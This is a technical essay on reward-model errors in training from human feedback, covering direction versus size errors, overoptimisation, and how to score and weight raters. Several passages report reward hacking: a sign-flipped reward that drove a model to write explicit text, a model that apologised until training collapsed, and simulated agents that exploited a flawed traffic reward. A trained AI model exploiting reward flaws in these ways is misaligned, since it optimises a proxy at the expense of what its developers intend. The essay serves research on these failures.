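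2. The dot product of the learned and true weights equals the total value that the user's changes have added.
3. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the total value added is at most 2BW√n.
4. By the feedback condition, the value added in each round is at least α times the regret, minus the slack. Rearranging this and dividing by *n* gives the bound.

Small improvements slow learning but don't stop it. If α falls from 1 to 0.1, the first term becomes ten times as large, and the system needs 100 times as many rounds to bring it back down. But in a test on Yahoo search data, regret at these two levels differed by far less than a factor of ten, probably because feedback that had to meet only the lower standard often exceeded it.

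Wrong-way feedback adds to the slack term, which does not shrink as *n* grows unless the mistakes become rarer or smaller. If the slack averages 2 and α is 0.25, the bound never falls below 8. Choosing a lower α for the analysis can remove the slack created by an undershoot smaller than α, but no positive α can remove the slack created by a wrong-way correction.

A weaker version of the condition has to hold only on average over the user's possible responses. The learner can ignore the size of each correction, but its success still depends on how bad the user's mistakes are. Suppose the possible improvement is 20, and a user has an 80% chance of adding 10 and a 20% chance of losing 15. The average gain is 5, so the condition holds with an α of 0.25 and no slack. If each mistake lost 45 instead, the average would be −1 and no positive α would work without slack, although direction accuracy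 would still be 80%.

Shivaswamy and Joachims checked whether clicks provide good enough feedback, using records of 16 students who searched Google to answer ten questions. Moving the clicked results to the top improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and worsened it for about 10%, according to relevance rankings by five assessors. Excluding ties, direction accuracy was about 86%. The clicks remained accurate when the researchers reversed the results or swapped the top two.

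### Uses with language models

*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) applies coactive learning to users' edits of a language model's text. This method requires only that the edited text be better than the draft, and so do the preference pairs that Misra and colleagues build from edits.

Users also give feedback in their replies to a chatbot. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether a model learns more from the content of this feedback, such as a request for clarification, than from its polarity alone. Adding the content helped on short questions written by people but not on longer, more complex ones. Polarity does not show how an answer should change, but the mixed result suggests that even a more specific direction can be hard to use when a task has many parts.

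### When direction is enough

The theorem that choices alone can't always identify the best model concerns labels that never compare one prompt with another, so it is consistent with these results. A robot's user weighs one goal against another. If a short flight path passes close to a pillar, a push away from the pillar shows that the user considers the extra clearance worth the extra distance. Repeated pushes show how much extra distance the user would accept for a given amount of clearance.

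Coactive learning can cover many prompts, but its guarantee assumes that one set of weights gives the true value of every output. A system that finds those weights can show the best output for each prompt, so it never has to accept a worse output on one prompt to get a better one on another. If no such weights exist, the mismatch is counted as slack. In another test on the Yahoo data, no linear model could fit the relevance ratings perfectly, and regret settled above zero.

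Ordinary preference datasets rarely meet the conditions that let Jin and colleagues' robots learn from direction alone:

| Condition | Robot corrections | Typical preference dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One objective | One person teaching one task | Many raters with different standards |
| Feedback on the latest attempt | A new motion after each correction | Often one choice per pair, collected in advance |
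| Trade-offs within each judgment | One motion combines several goals | Each label covers a single prompt |
| Few things to learn | 4 to 7 weights | Often billions of parameters |

The last condition matters because the guaranteed progress per correction shrinks as the number of weights grows. With a million weights, the 1 − 1/*r* rule could require about 693,000 corrections to halve the space. Feedback also has to cover the situations that matter. In the drone game, every target was above the gate, so the drone learned where the gate's top edge was but not where its bottom edge was.

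Developers could come closer to these conditions by asking for corrections to a model's overall behaviour. After each round of training, the health service from the earlier example could say whether the next version should give more priority to medical answers or to cover letters. If there were only a few such priorities to set, developers could learn how to balance them from a series of directions.

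## Which reward errors change the trained model's behaviour

An error in a reward model matters only if training turns it into different behaviour. The earlier formula for the ideal result of training with a drift penalty gave the odds between two responses. It can also be written for the probability of a single response, the form that *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, used to check how close its trained models came to the best possible ones. With *p₀* for a response's starting probability, *r* for its reward and τ for the strength of the pull towards the starting model:

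p = p₀ · e^(r/τ) / Z

*Z* makes the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1. The penalty is τ times the KL divergence, a measure of drift equal to the average of ln(p / p₀) over the trained model's responses. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one response to another can't increase the average reward minus the penalty, so r − τ ln(p / p₀) must be the same for every response. Rearranging that condition gives the formula. A smaller τ allows more drift and therefore stronger optimisation.

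### Two possible responses

Suppose the model is equally likely to give response A, which is worth 2, and response B, which is worth 0. With τ = 1, errors in the learned gap have these effects:

| Learned gap | Error | Probability of A | Average value minus drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 88% | 1.43 |
| 1 | Gap halved | 73% | 1.35 |
| 4 | Gap doubled | 98% | 1.36 |
| −2 | Gap reversed | 12% | −0.09 |
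| No training | | 50% | 1.00 |

Only the reversal does worse than no training. Doubling the gap produces the better response more often than the correct gap does, but it also causes more drift. If the drift penalty reflects real harm and the true gap is small, the extra drift outweighs the benefit once the reward model exaggerates the gap more than about twofold, leaving the model worse off than no training. Numerical corrections have the same limit, a β of 2.

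If a reward model halves every gap, training with penalty strength τ = 1 gives the same result as training on the correct gaps with τ = 2. Developers who try several penalty strengths can therefore compensate for a uniform size error without knowing it exists, but no positive τ can fix a reversed gap.

The 2019 OpenAI team accidentally reversed every gap between rewards when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, they write, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty. As a result, training pushed the model toward text that would get the lowest ratings while keeping its language natural. The instructions had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only such text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training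 had finished.

Every gap in that run had the right size, so the reward would have scored a perfect 1 on the Pearson Distance Correlation. Multiplying the reward by −1 would have fixed it completely. Errors from human feedback are rarely so uniform, and with more than two responses it is harder to tell whether an error is in direction or size.

### Three responses

Take three equally likely responses with true values of 3, 2 and 0, again with τ = 1. The table shows how often the trained model gives each one:

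| Learned rewards | First | Second | Third | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 |
| 3, 2, 0 (correct) | 71% | 26% | 4% | 2.64 |
| 3, 4, 0 | 27% | 72% | 1% | 2.24 |
| 3, 2, 1.9 | 59% | 22% | 20% | 2.20 |

In the third row, the reward model overrates the second response by 2. This reverses the gap between the first two responses, from +1 to −1, and doubles the gap between the second and third. The gap between the first and third stays correct. Direction and size are properties of a pair of responses, so an error in one response's score can change the direction of the gap in one pair and only its size in another.

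Training still helped despite the reversal, because the model almost stopped giving the worst response. In the last row, the reward model ranks all three responses correctly but overrates the worst one by 1.9, and the average value is slightly lower than with the reversal. A reward model that ranks every response correctly can therefore lead to a worse trained model than one that gets the order wrong.

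### Weighting reversals by the true gap

Most reversals happen between responses of similar quality, since a small error is enough to cause one. Suppose the error in each learned gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Giving the worse response instead of the better one costs the true gap, so the expected cost is the chance of a reversal times the gap:

| True gap | Chance of reversal | Expected cost |
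|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.004 |

The closest pairs reverse nearly half the time but cost little. Ordinary accuracy counts these reversals as heavily as any others. A better measure weights each one by how much it matters:

Gap-weighted direction error = (sum of true gaps in reversed pairs) / (sum of true gaps in all pairs)

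All gaps count as positive here. In the example with three responses, the true gaps are 1, 2 and 3, and only the smallest reverses, so the unweighted error is one third and the weighted error is one sixth.

The two measures can also rank two reward models differently. Suppose nine pairs have a gap of 0.2 and one has a gap of 4. A reward model that reverses three of the small gaps is 70% accurate and has a weighted error of 0.6 / 5.8, or 10%. One that reverses only the large gap is 90% accurate but has a weighted error of 4 / 5.8, or 69%.

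Calculating the weighted error requires the true gaps, which nobody has for real text. The closest substitute is the accuracy in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, which is weighted by willingness to pay. Subtracting that accuracy from 100% gives a weighted error.

### Errors among the best responses

The gap-weighted error treats a reversal between two excellent responses like an equally large one between two terrible responses. Training does not, because it makes high-scoring responses much more common and low-scoring ones rare. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how much this matters when the starting model's responses have true values spread evenly from 0 to 1. They considered reward models that put the responses in the wrong order but keep the same overall spread of scores. The amount of drift then depends only on τ, and with *v(u)* for the true value of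 the response that scores *u*:

Average true value = ∫ v(u) e^(u/τ) du / [τ(e^(1/τ) − 1)], with *u* running from 0 to 1

The formula gives these results when the reward model reverses the order within one half of the responses:

| Order of responses | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Worst half reversed | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Best half reversed | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

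Both errors reverse a quarter of all pairs and have a gap-weighted error of 12.5%. They are almost equally harmless under weak optimisation. Under strong optimisation, reversing the order within the worst half does not lower the average, while reversing it within the best half brings the average back close to the untrained model's 0.50. Zhang and colleagues also found that a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly comes close to the best possible result once the trained model has drifted a moderate distance from its starting point.

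The experiments with language models fit this theory but don't rule out other explanations. GPT-4.1 wrote scoring rubrics and refined them by comparing pairs of responses. Training on rubrics refined with one pair from a stronger model gave a 26.5% win rate against a fixed competitor on health questions, compared with 22.4% for one pair from a weaker model. Using four varied pairs from strong models raised the win rate to 34.4%. However, better examples may improve a rubric in ways other than helping it rank the best responses. GPT-4.1 also judged the results.

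### Whether accuracy predicts the trained model

A reward model's accuracy on pairs would predict the quality of the model it trains if reversals were the only errors that mattered. Accuracy predicts quality best in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one, with no further training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models this way on seven sets of tasks, with 16 responses to choose from, and found a correlation of 0.87 between their scores on the benchmark and the quality of the responses they picked. Only the order of the rewards affects the choice, so a size error that leaves the order intact has no effect.

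In reinforcement learning, a reward model's benchmark score was much more weakly related to the trained model's performance. Malik and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model with 17 different reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training and 60.3 when trained with DPO instead. The worst reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the model to about the DPO level. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because developers had built them from a different base model than the one being trained. However, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which hides any later decline and may make the reward models look more alike than they are.

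Other results give less support to accuracy as a predictor of training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, treating a separate reward model's scores as the true reward. The correlation between accuracy and improvement in true reward was less than 0.4, and for some language models it was negative.

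Shang and colleagues improved on this somewhat with a measure called harm-aware accuracy. It does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the average for the language model's current responses, because training will make the rejected responses rarer anyway. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to responses that the language model was likely to write did not help consistently.

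### What the spread of scores adds

Accuracy predicts so little partly because it ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a language model's responses to the same prompt. This equals half the average squared reward gap, so it measures the size of the gaps but not their direction. The paper proves that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly.

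They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, again with another reward model as the true standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. All had the same overall scale, so a difference in variance was not just a difference in units. Four of the rewards had these properties:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses |
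|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one inaccurate reward model worked better than the true reward. Across the six reward models, the improvement in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, because the researchers built one of only six reward models to be perfectly accurate but slow to improve the language model.

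Accuracy mattered more in longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell with the inaccurate reward models. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores but not in the true reward, because its rankings were poor. Variance therefore mainly affects the speed of training, while accuracy affects the true reward it eventually reaches. Both matter in practice because developers often stop after a few passes.

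Shang and colleagues show that some size errors can speed up learning. In a simplified model of training with one prompt and no drift penalty, the log-odds of a response grow at a speed that depends on its probability times its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Suppose the best response is worth 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and the rest are worth −1. The average reward is −0.62, which gives these speeds:

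- **Best response:** 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016
- **Mediocre response:** 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284

The mediocre response grows over 17 times as fast as the best one and soon crowds it out. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. If the reward model instead scores the mediocre response at −1, the gap between it and the best response is ten times too large, but this error helps because only the best response then has a positive advantage.

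The same thing happened when a language model was trained to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half credit for following one could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only full success taught both. Half credit worked well when the two were about equally hard, and in some other cases it succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

### Why strong optimisation favours overrated responses

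Suppose a model gives a certain bad response once in a thousand times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 8 points above all the others. Among random pairs of the model's responses, only 0.2% contain one bad response and one ordinary one, so the reward model can still be 99.8% accurate. The formula for the ideal result shows how common the bad response becomes:

| τ | Probability after training |
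|---|---|
| 2 | 5% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% |

If the reward model had instead scored a rare good response 8 points too low, the trained model would lose at most one response in a thousand. Overrating a rare response is therefore far more dangerous than underrating it by the same amount. Best-of-N sampling has the same weakness. The overrated bad response is selected 1.6% of the time when there are 16 responses to choose from, and 63% of the time when there are 1,000.

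Shang and colleagues prove that errors on improbable responses have a negligible effect, but only for a fixed length of training. The probability below which their guarantee holds shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Their result is therefore compatible with this example, because a rare overrated response may be harmless in a short run but dominate a long one.

Real reward models make such errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long response to a mathematics problem, with many steps of reasoning, that scored higher than 99.8% of all responses although its answer was wrong and it ignored the required format. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The language model apologised more and more until training collapsed.

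Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage builds up. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised language models against them. The true reward first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* for constants that depend on the reward model, these curves fitted the true reward:

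Best-of-N: d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted it to samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels gave higher true rewards. A drift penalty did not raise the true reward available at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model.

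In the 2022 experiment, the true standard labelled every pair correctly, so the smaller models' mistakes in generalising from those labels were enough to cause the decline. Random error alone probably can't explain it. If a learned score equals the true value plus independent noise, and extreme noise is very rare, selecting for high scores raises the true value more slowly than the scores but never lowers it. If the true value and the noise have equal variances, the true value rises half as fast as the score. A decline requires either noise with frequent extreme values or errors that depend on what the response contains.

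### Direction, size or systematic error

The argument that direction errors are the main cause of misspecification rests on the two-response example, the OpenAI bug and best-of-N sampling, where only the order of responses matters. But a human error in direction does not always produce one in the reward. Unlike flips that follow a feature such as length, random flips only shrink the reward gaps on average, and a lower τ can partly offset this.

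Size has a stronger case than the example with two responses suggests. It affects how fast a model learns and, since gaps on different prompts compete for the same limited drift, which prompts improve most. Yet many size errors are mild. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards for simulated tasks and trained increasingly large models on them:

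| Flaw in the reward | Cases in which larger models did worse on the true reward |
|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong measure of the goal | 3 of 4 |
| Right measure, but only part of the area covered | 1 of 1 |

In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short journey for everyone, but the flawed reward measured average speed. Small models let cars merge onto the motorway, while larger ones kept the motorway traffic moving fast by stopping the merging cars altogether.

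Wrong weights were less harmful, but nine hand-made cases can't establish a general rate. One of the three wrongly weighted rewards that seemed harmless, for an Atari game, lowered the true reward when the researchers trained for longer. An error in the size of a weight can also become an error in direction by reversing the ranking of two replies. Suppose accuracy and brevity matter equally, but a reward model gives brevity only a fifth of its proper weight. A reply with 2 points for accuracy and none for brevity is truly worth 2, and a reply with 1 point for accuracy and 2 for brevity is worth 3. The reward model scores them 2 and 1.4, so it ranks the worse reply higher.

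The evidence is strongest for systematic error, and above all for features that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, which raters' choices reward but which has no real connection to quality. With *q* and *s* for the two parts and *k* for the weight on the true one, the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability also splits in two:

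e^(r/τ) = e^(kq/τ) × e^((1−k)s/τ)

The second factor grows with optimisation whether or not the response is good. Suppose A is truly better by 1, but B has 3 more points of the spurious feature. If the reward gives true quality a weight of 0.8 and the spurious feature 0.2, A leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, B leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and training promotes the wrong response. A small increase in the credit for a spurious feature can therefore turn a size error into a direction error. The paper gives an example in which training lowers the share of acceptable responses even though the reward had looked predictive on the training data.

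Systematic errors in one domain can also spread to others. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain inverted its preferences in seven others. The same data inverted the underlying language model's preferences less completely.

Consistently over-rewarding some feature is probably more dangerous than making random errors in the direction or size of corrections. Among random errors, those in direction matter more, because a reversed correction can leave a model worse than it started. But no study described here has compared all these errors at equal strength.

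### An experiment to separate them

The comparison needs a known true reward, for which a large reward model could stand in, as in the 2022 overoptimisation study. Researchers could then damage copies of it in four ways:

| | Random | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| **Size** | Stretch or squeeze the gaps on randomly chosen prompts | Squeeze the gaps on one kind of prompt, such as medical questions |
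| **Direction** | Reorder responses by adding noise computed from their exact text | Reorder responses by adding credit for length |

When the researchers change the size of the score gaps, they must keep the order of responses to each prompt the same. When they change the order, they should assign the original set of scores to the new order, as in Zhang and colleagues' calculation, so that the spread of scores stays the same. They should also match the four versions on the average squared error of their score gaps, because otherwise the experiment would show only which error they had made larger.

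Researchers could then train the same language model on each version, with several values of τ and several repeats, and record the true reward throughout training, not just at its peak. If direction is the main problem, both reordered versions should end up worse than both resized ones. If systematic error is the main problem, the true reward should fall late in training under the two systematic versions but level off under the random ones. If the effect of size disappears with longer training, that would mean size mostly affects how fast the model learns.

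The artificial data Kaufmann and colleagues used to test their measures could serve as a template. Razin and colleagues' squeezed reward already covers one kind of magnitude error.

A second stage would put the errors into the human feedback instead of the reward. Researchers could start with correct preferences and strengths, reverse some preferences and exaggerate others, train a reward model on each version, and count the reward gaps with the wrong sign or the wrong size. This would show which human errors of direction become errors of magnitude in the reward model, and vice versa. People should also judge a sample of the final responses, because a language model could learn to exploit flaws in the reward model used as the ground truth.

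## Using the scores to weight, rescale and train raters

A developer who has scored a rater on both direction and size can choose a remedy that fits the rater's mistakes. In this table, the median β covers only corrections in the right direction:

| Pattern | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Right way, right distance | Direction 90%, median β 1 | Use the corrections as they are |
| Right way, wrong distance | Direction 90%, median β 2 | Rescale, here by about half |
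| Often the wrong way | Direction 55%, median β 1 | Train, give a different task or exclude |
| Nearly always the wrong way | Direction 10% | Check whether the rater misread the scale |
| Varies by topic | Direction 90% on medicine, 55% on law | Send this rater medical items only |

To find the pattern, the developer can work through four steps:

1. Mix outputs that have reference answers into the rater's ordinary work.
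2. Compare direction accuracy with the chance rate. If the rater does no better than chance, rescaling has nothing useful to work with.
3. Split the results by topic, and by whether the rater moved the output up or down.
4. Estimate the rescaling factor λ from half of the items and try it on the other half. Keep it only if it reduces the error there.

Step 4 uses λ because the median β can make a sensible rater's corrections look too small. Suppose a rater correctly believes that an output has a 60% chance of needing +10 and a 40% chance of needing −10. The best correction for squared error is the average, +2. β is 0.2 whenever the direction is right, so rescaling by β would make every correction five times as large, including those in the wrong direction, and raise the average squared error from 96 to 160. λ is calculated from all the corrections, whether or not their direction is right,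 and equals 1 here, so these corrections need no rescaling.

Experts more often need to shrink their corrections than enlarge them. *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010) found that experts in 35 countries who adjusted forecasts of drug sales put too much weight on their own contribution. With preference labels, a developer can rescale only the stated strengths of the preferences.

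A low direction score isn't always the rater's fault. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) notes that items with known answers can reveal problems in the annotation interface as well as raters who need retraining or removal. If most raters get the same item wrong, the developer should check the instructions and the reference answer first.

### How many reference items it takes

To estimate a direction accuracy of about 70% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of reference items needed is:

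n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 320

Fewer items give a much rougher estimate:

| Reference items | Margin of error at 70% |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 points |
| 50 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 320 | ±5 points |
| 900 | ±3 points |

Rating 320 items would take nearly 13 hours at the pace of participants in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, about 25 ratings an hour. Routing by topic requires 320 items for each topic. It also makes false positives more likely. If a developer tests a rater on ten topics at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look unusual when none is. The developer should therefore check that any apparent weakness recurs on new items before acting on it.

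Catching careless raters takes far fewer items if the questions are easy. Suppose careful raters answer 95% of them correctly and people who click at random answer 50% correctly. A pass mark of 16 out of 20 would let through 99.7% of the careful raters and only 0.6% of the random ones. Such a test measures whether raters are paying attention, but not how well they judge difficult cases.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

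When several raters label the same pair, the more accurate ones should count for more. Suppose that either response is equally likely to be better. If a rater with accuracy *p* chooses A, the odds that A is better are p / (1 − p). If raters make their mistakes independently, each further vote multiplies the odds by that rater's own ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so each vote gets this weight:

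Weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that this is the best possible rule when errors are independent and accuracies are known.

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time, enough to outvote five such raters but not six. A rater who is right less than 50% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other response.

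In practice, accuracies always have to be estimated, a case Berend and Kontorovich also consider. A rater who gets all 20 reference items right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. To prevent this, the developer can pull each estimate towards the group's average. If the average is 75%, adding 30 imaginary items at that accuracy gives an estimate of (20 + 22.5) / 50 = 85% and a weight of 1.73. As the rater completes more real items, the imaginary ones matter less.

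*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) tested weighting in simulations with six judges, estimating the weights from the judges' votes. Weighted votes were more accurate than equally weighted ones whenever the judges differed in quality. But the simulated judges made mistakes independently of one another, which real raters often don't.

### When raters share a bias

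Suppose the long answer is better in half of all pairs and the short answer in the rest. Raters normally choose correctly 80% of the time. But in a fifth of the pairs where the short answer is better, the long one looks so thorough that raters choose it 80% of the time. Each rater's overall accuracy is then 74%.

If five raters all choose the long answer, the weights imply a 99.5% chance that it is better, but the true chance is 83%. Even a thousand unanimous raters would not raise the true chance, because raters favour the long answer just as strongly in the misleading pairs as in those where it is better.

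Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a system which treats such votes as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Weighting by accuracy can't prevent this, because the raters may all have the same accuracy and make the same mistakes.

A common measure of the problem is the effective number of raters. With *k* raters and an average correlation of ρ between their errors:

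Effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, with the majority answer of 100 people as the reference. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent. Weighting the models by accuracy, or by error rates estimated with a standard statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and that of independent judges.

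The same problem appears in preference data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones on pairs from RewardBench, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors. People seem to share fewer mistakes, since Kohli calculated that human annotators had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets.

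Larger panels can hide a shared bias by reducing random error. In an example from *Decision System Engineering* (2026), averaging the judgments of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 removes bias about as well as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. It still cuts the noise to 29% of one evaluator's, so the result looks much more reliable than it is.

Reference items can expose a shared bias if they include cases where the bias leads to the wrong answer. In the example with long and short answers, raters would score 80% when the long answer was better and 68% when the short one was. But using these two rates instead of the overall accuracy lowers the implied chance only from 99.5% to 99%, because the calculation still treats the five votes as independent evidence.

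The developer therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as a fact check or an expert who is less likely to be swayed by length. Yang and colleagues' method jointly estimates the chance that a label is right and the chance that a shared bias is affecting the raters. These estimates determine whether to accept the label, have someone check it, collect a new one or send the case to an arbitrator. In simulations where bias made repeated checks unreliable, this reduced the combined penalty for errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with estimating the two chances separately. The gain is modest, and the method requires knowing how strongly each bias affects raters.

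### What each score rewards

Raters who know how a developer scores them may change their corrections to suit. Suppose a rater believes that an output has a 60% chance of needing +1 and a 40% chance of needing −10:

| Correction | Chance of the right direction | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.6 | 40.6 |
| +0.01 | 60% | 4.6 | 40.7 |
| +1 | 60% | 4.4 | 48.4 |
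| −3.4 | 40% | 5.3 | 29.0 |
| −10 | 40% | 6.6 | 72.6 |

Suppose the right change to an output is +1 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If only direction counts, the rater should move the output up, and +0.01 scores as well as +1. If squared error counts, the best correction is the average of the possible changes, 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, which goes in the less likely direction. A rater who always entered +1 in such cases would have a direction accuracy of 60% but a λ of −3.4. This rater picked the more likely direction and ignored the sizes of the possible changes, but the scores look like those of someone who misread the scale.

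Scores based only on size can reward too much caution. Suppose a manager penalises corrections that more than double the error. A correction smaller than the model's error can never do that, so a rater can avoid the penalty by making only small changes, even when they know a large one is necessary.

Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, argues that most people care more about being exactly right than about how far off they are when they're wrong. In one of 16 studies, participants saw the number of spotted petals on each of 35 flowers and predicted the number on the next one. The average was 3.2, the median 4 and the most common number 5. About 68% of participants predicted within half a petal of 5. Three similar studies, on flight departures, lunch purchases and product ratings, showed the same pattern.

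Confusion doesn't explain these choices. The results were similar among participants who estimated the average accurately. In the two studies that tested skill with numbers, more skilled participants were more likely to choose the most common value. Dietvorst paid nothing for accurate predictions, to avoid influencing which value people chose. In other studies with money at stake, people still preferred forecasting models built to be exactly right more often, rather than to avoid large errors.

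These participants predicted outcomes instead of correcting a model, but raters may well think the same way. In the example above, a rater trying to be exactly right would enter +1. A developer who wants the average should ask for it in the instructions and use a score that rewards it.

Several remedies are available, each with its own weakness:

| Remedy | What it discourages | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
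| Score the gain in squared error | Token changes, ignoring the stakes | A few large errors dominate |
| Ask for probabilities | Hiding doubt | More work for raters |
| Weight items by their stakes | Neglecting serious cases | Someone has to set the weights |
| Hide reference items among ordinary ones | Careless work | Raters may learn to spot them |

Probabilities need a proper scoring rule, one that gives raters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Under the Brier score, for example, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. A rater who believes an output has a 60% chance of being too low expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.40 for saying 100%. For a single-number estimate, squared error similarly rewards raters for reporting the average they expect.

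If the developer weights scores by stakes and sets the weights before anyone knows the needed change, raters still score best by answering honestly. Weighting direction by the size of the needed change can instead reward a rater for choosing the less likely direction. In the example, moving the output down would earn 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average, while moving it up would earn only 0.6. This makes the rater account for the larger possible error, but the answer no longer shows which direction the rater thinks is more likely.

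Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied hidden reference items for preference labels. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred items with clear answers and the same format as ordinary work. Their candidates were the pairs a reward model was most certain about. On most of the six datasets tested, the model agreed with more than 90% of the human labels for the most certain tenth of pairs. As the researchers suggest, experts should still check the items, because a reward model can be both certain and biased.

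Liu and colleagues compared these hidden items with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option, in an experiment with 90 annotators. Annotators who got every hidden item right were more accurate on the other pairs, and the difference was larger than with the attention checks. So the hidden items were better at identifying good annotators, but this comparison doesn't show that the items made anyone work harder.

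Their theory suggests a limit to paying bonuses for such tests. If annotators' effort were fixed and well above the pass mark, the role of luck would shrink exponentially as the number of hidden items, n, grew. But annotators who know that a longer test is more reliable can reduce their effort until they are just above the pass mark, where luck still matters. The variance in who gets the bonus then falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

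### Criticism of judging people by forecast value added

Companies already score people's corrections with forecast value added, which measures how much each person or department reduces a forecast's error. Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, argues against using it continuously, though it may serve as a one-off check on overconfident planners. Doherty works for Lokad, a supply-chain optimisation company, and favours automated forecasting.

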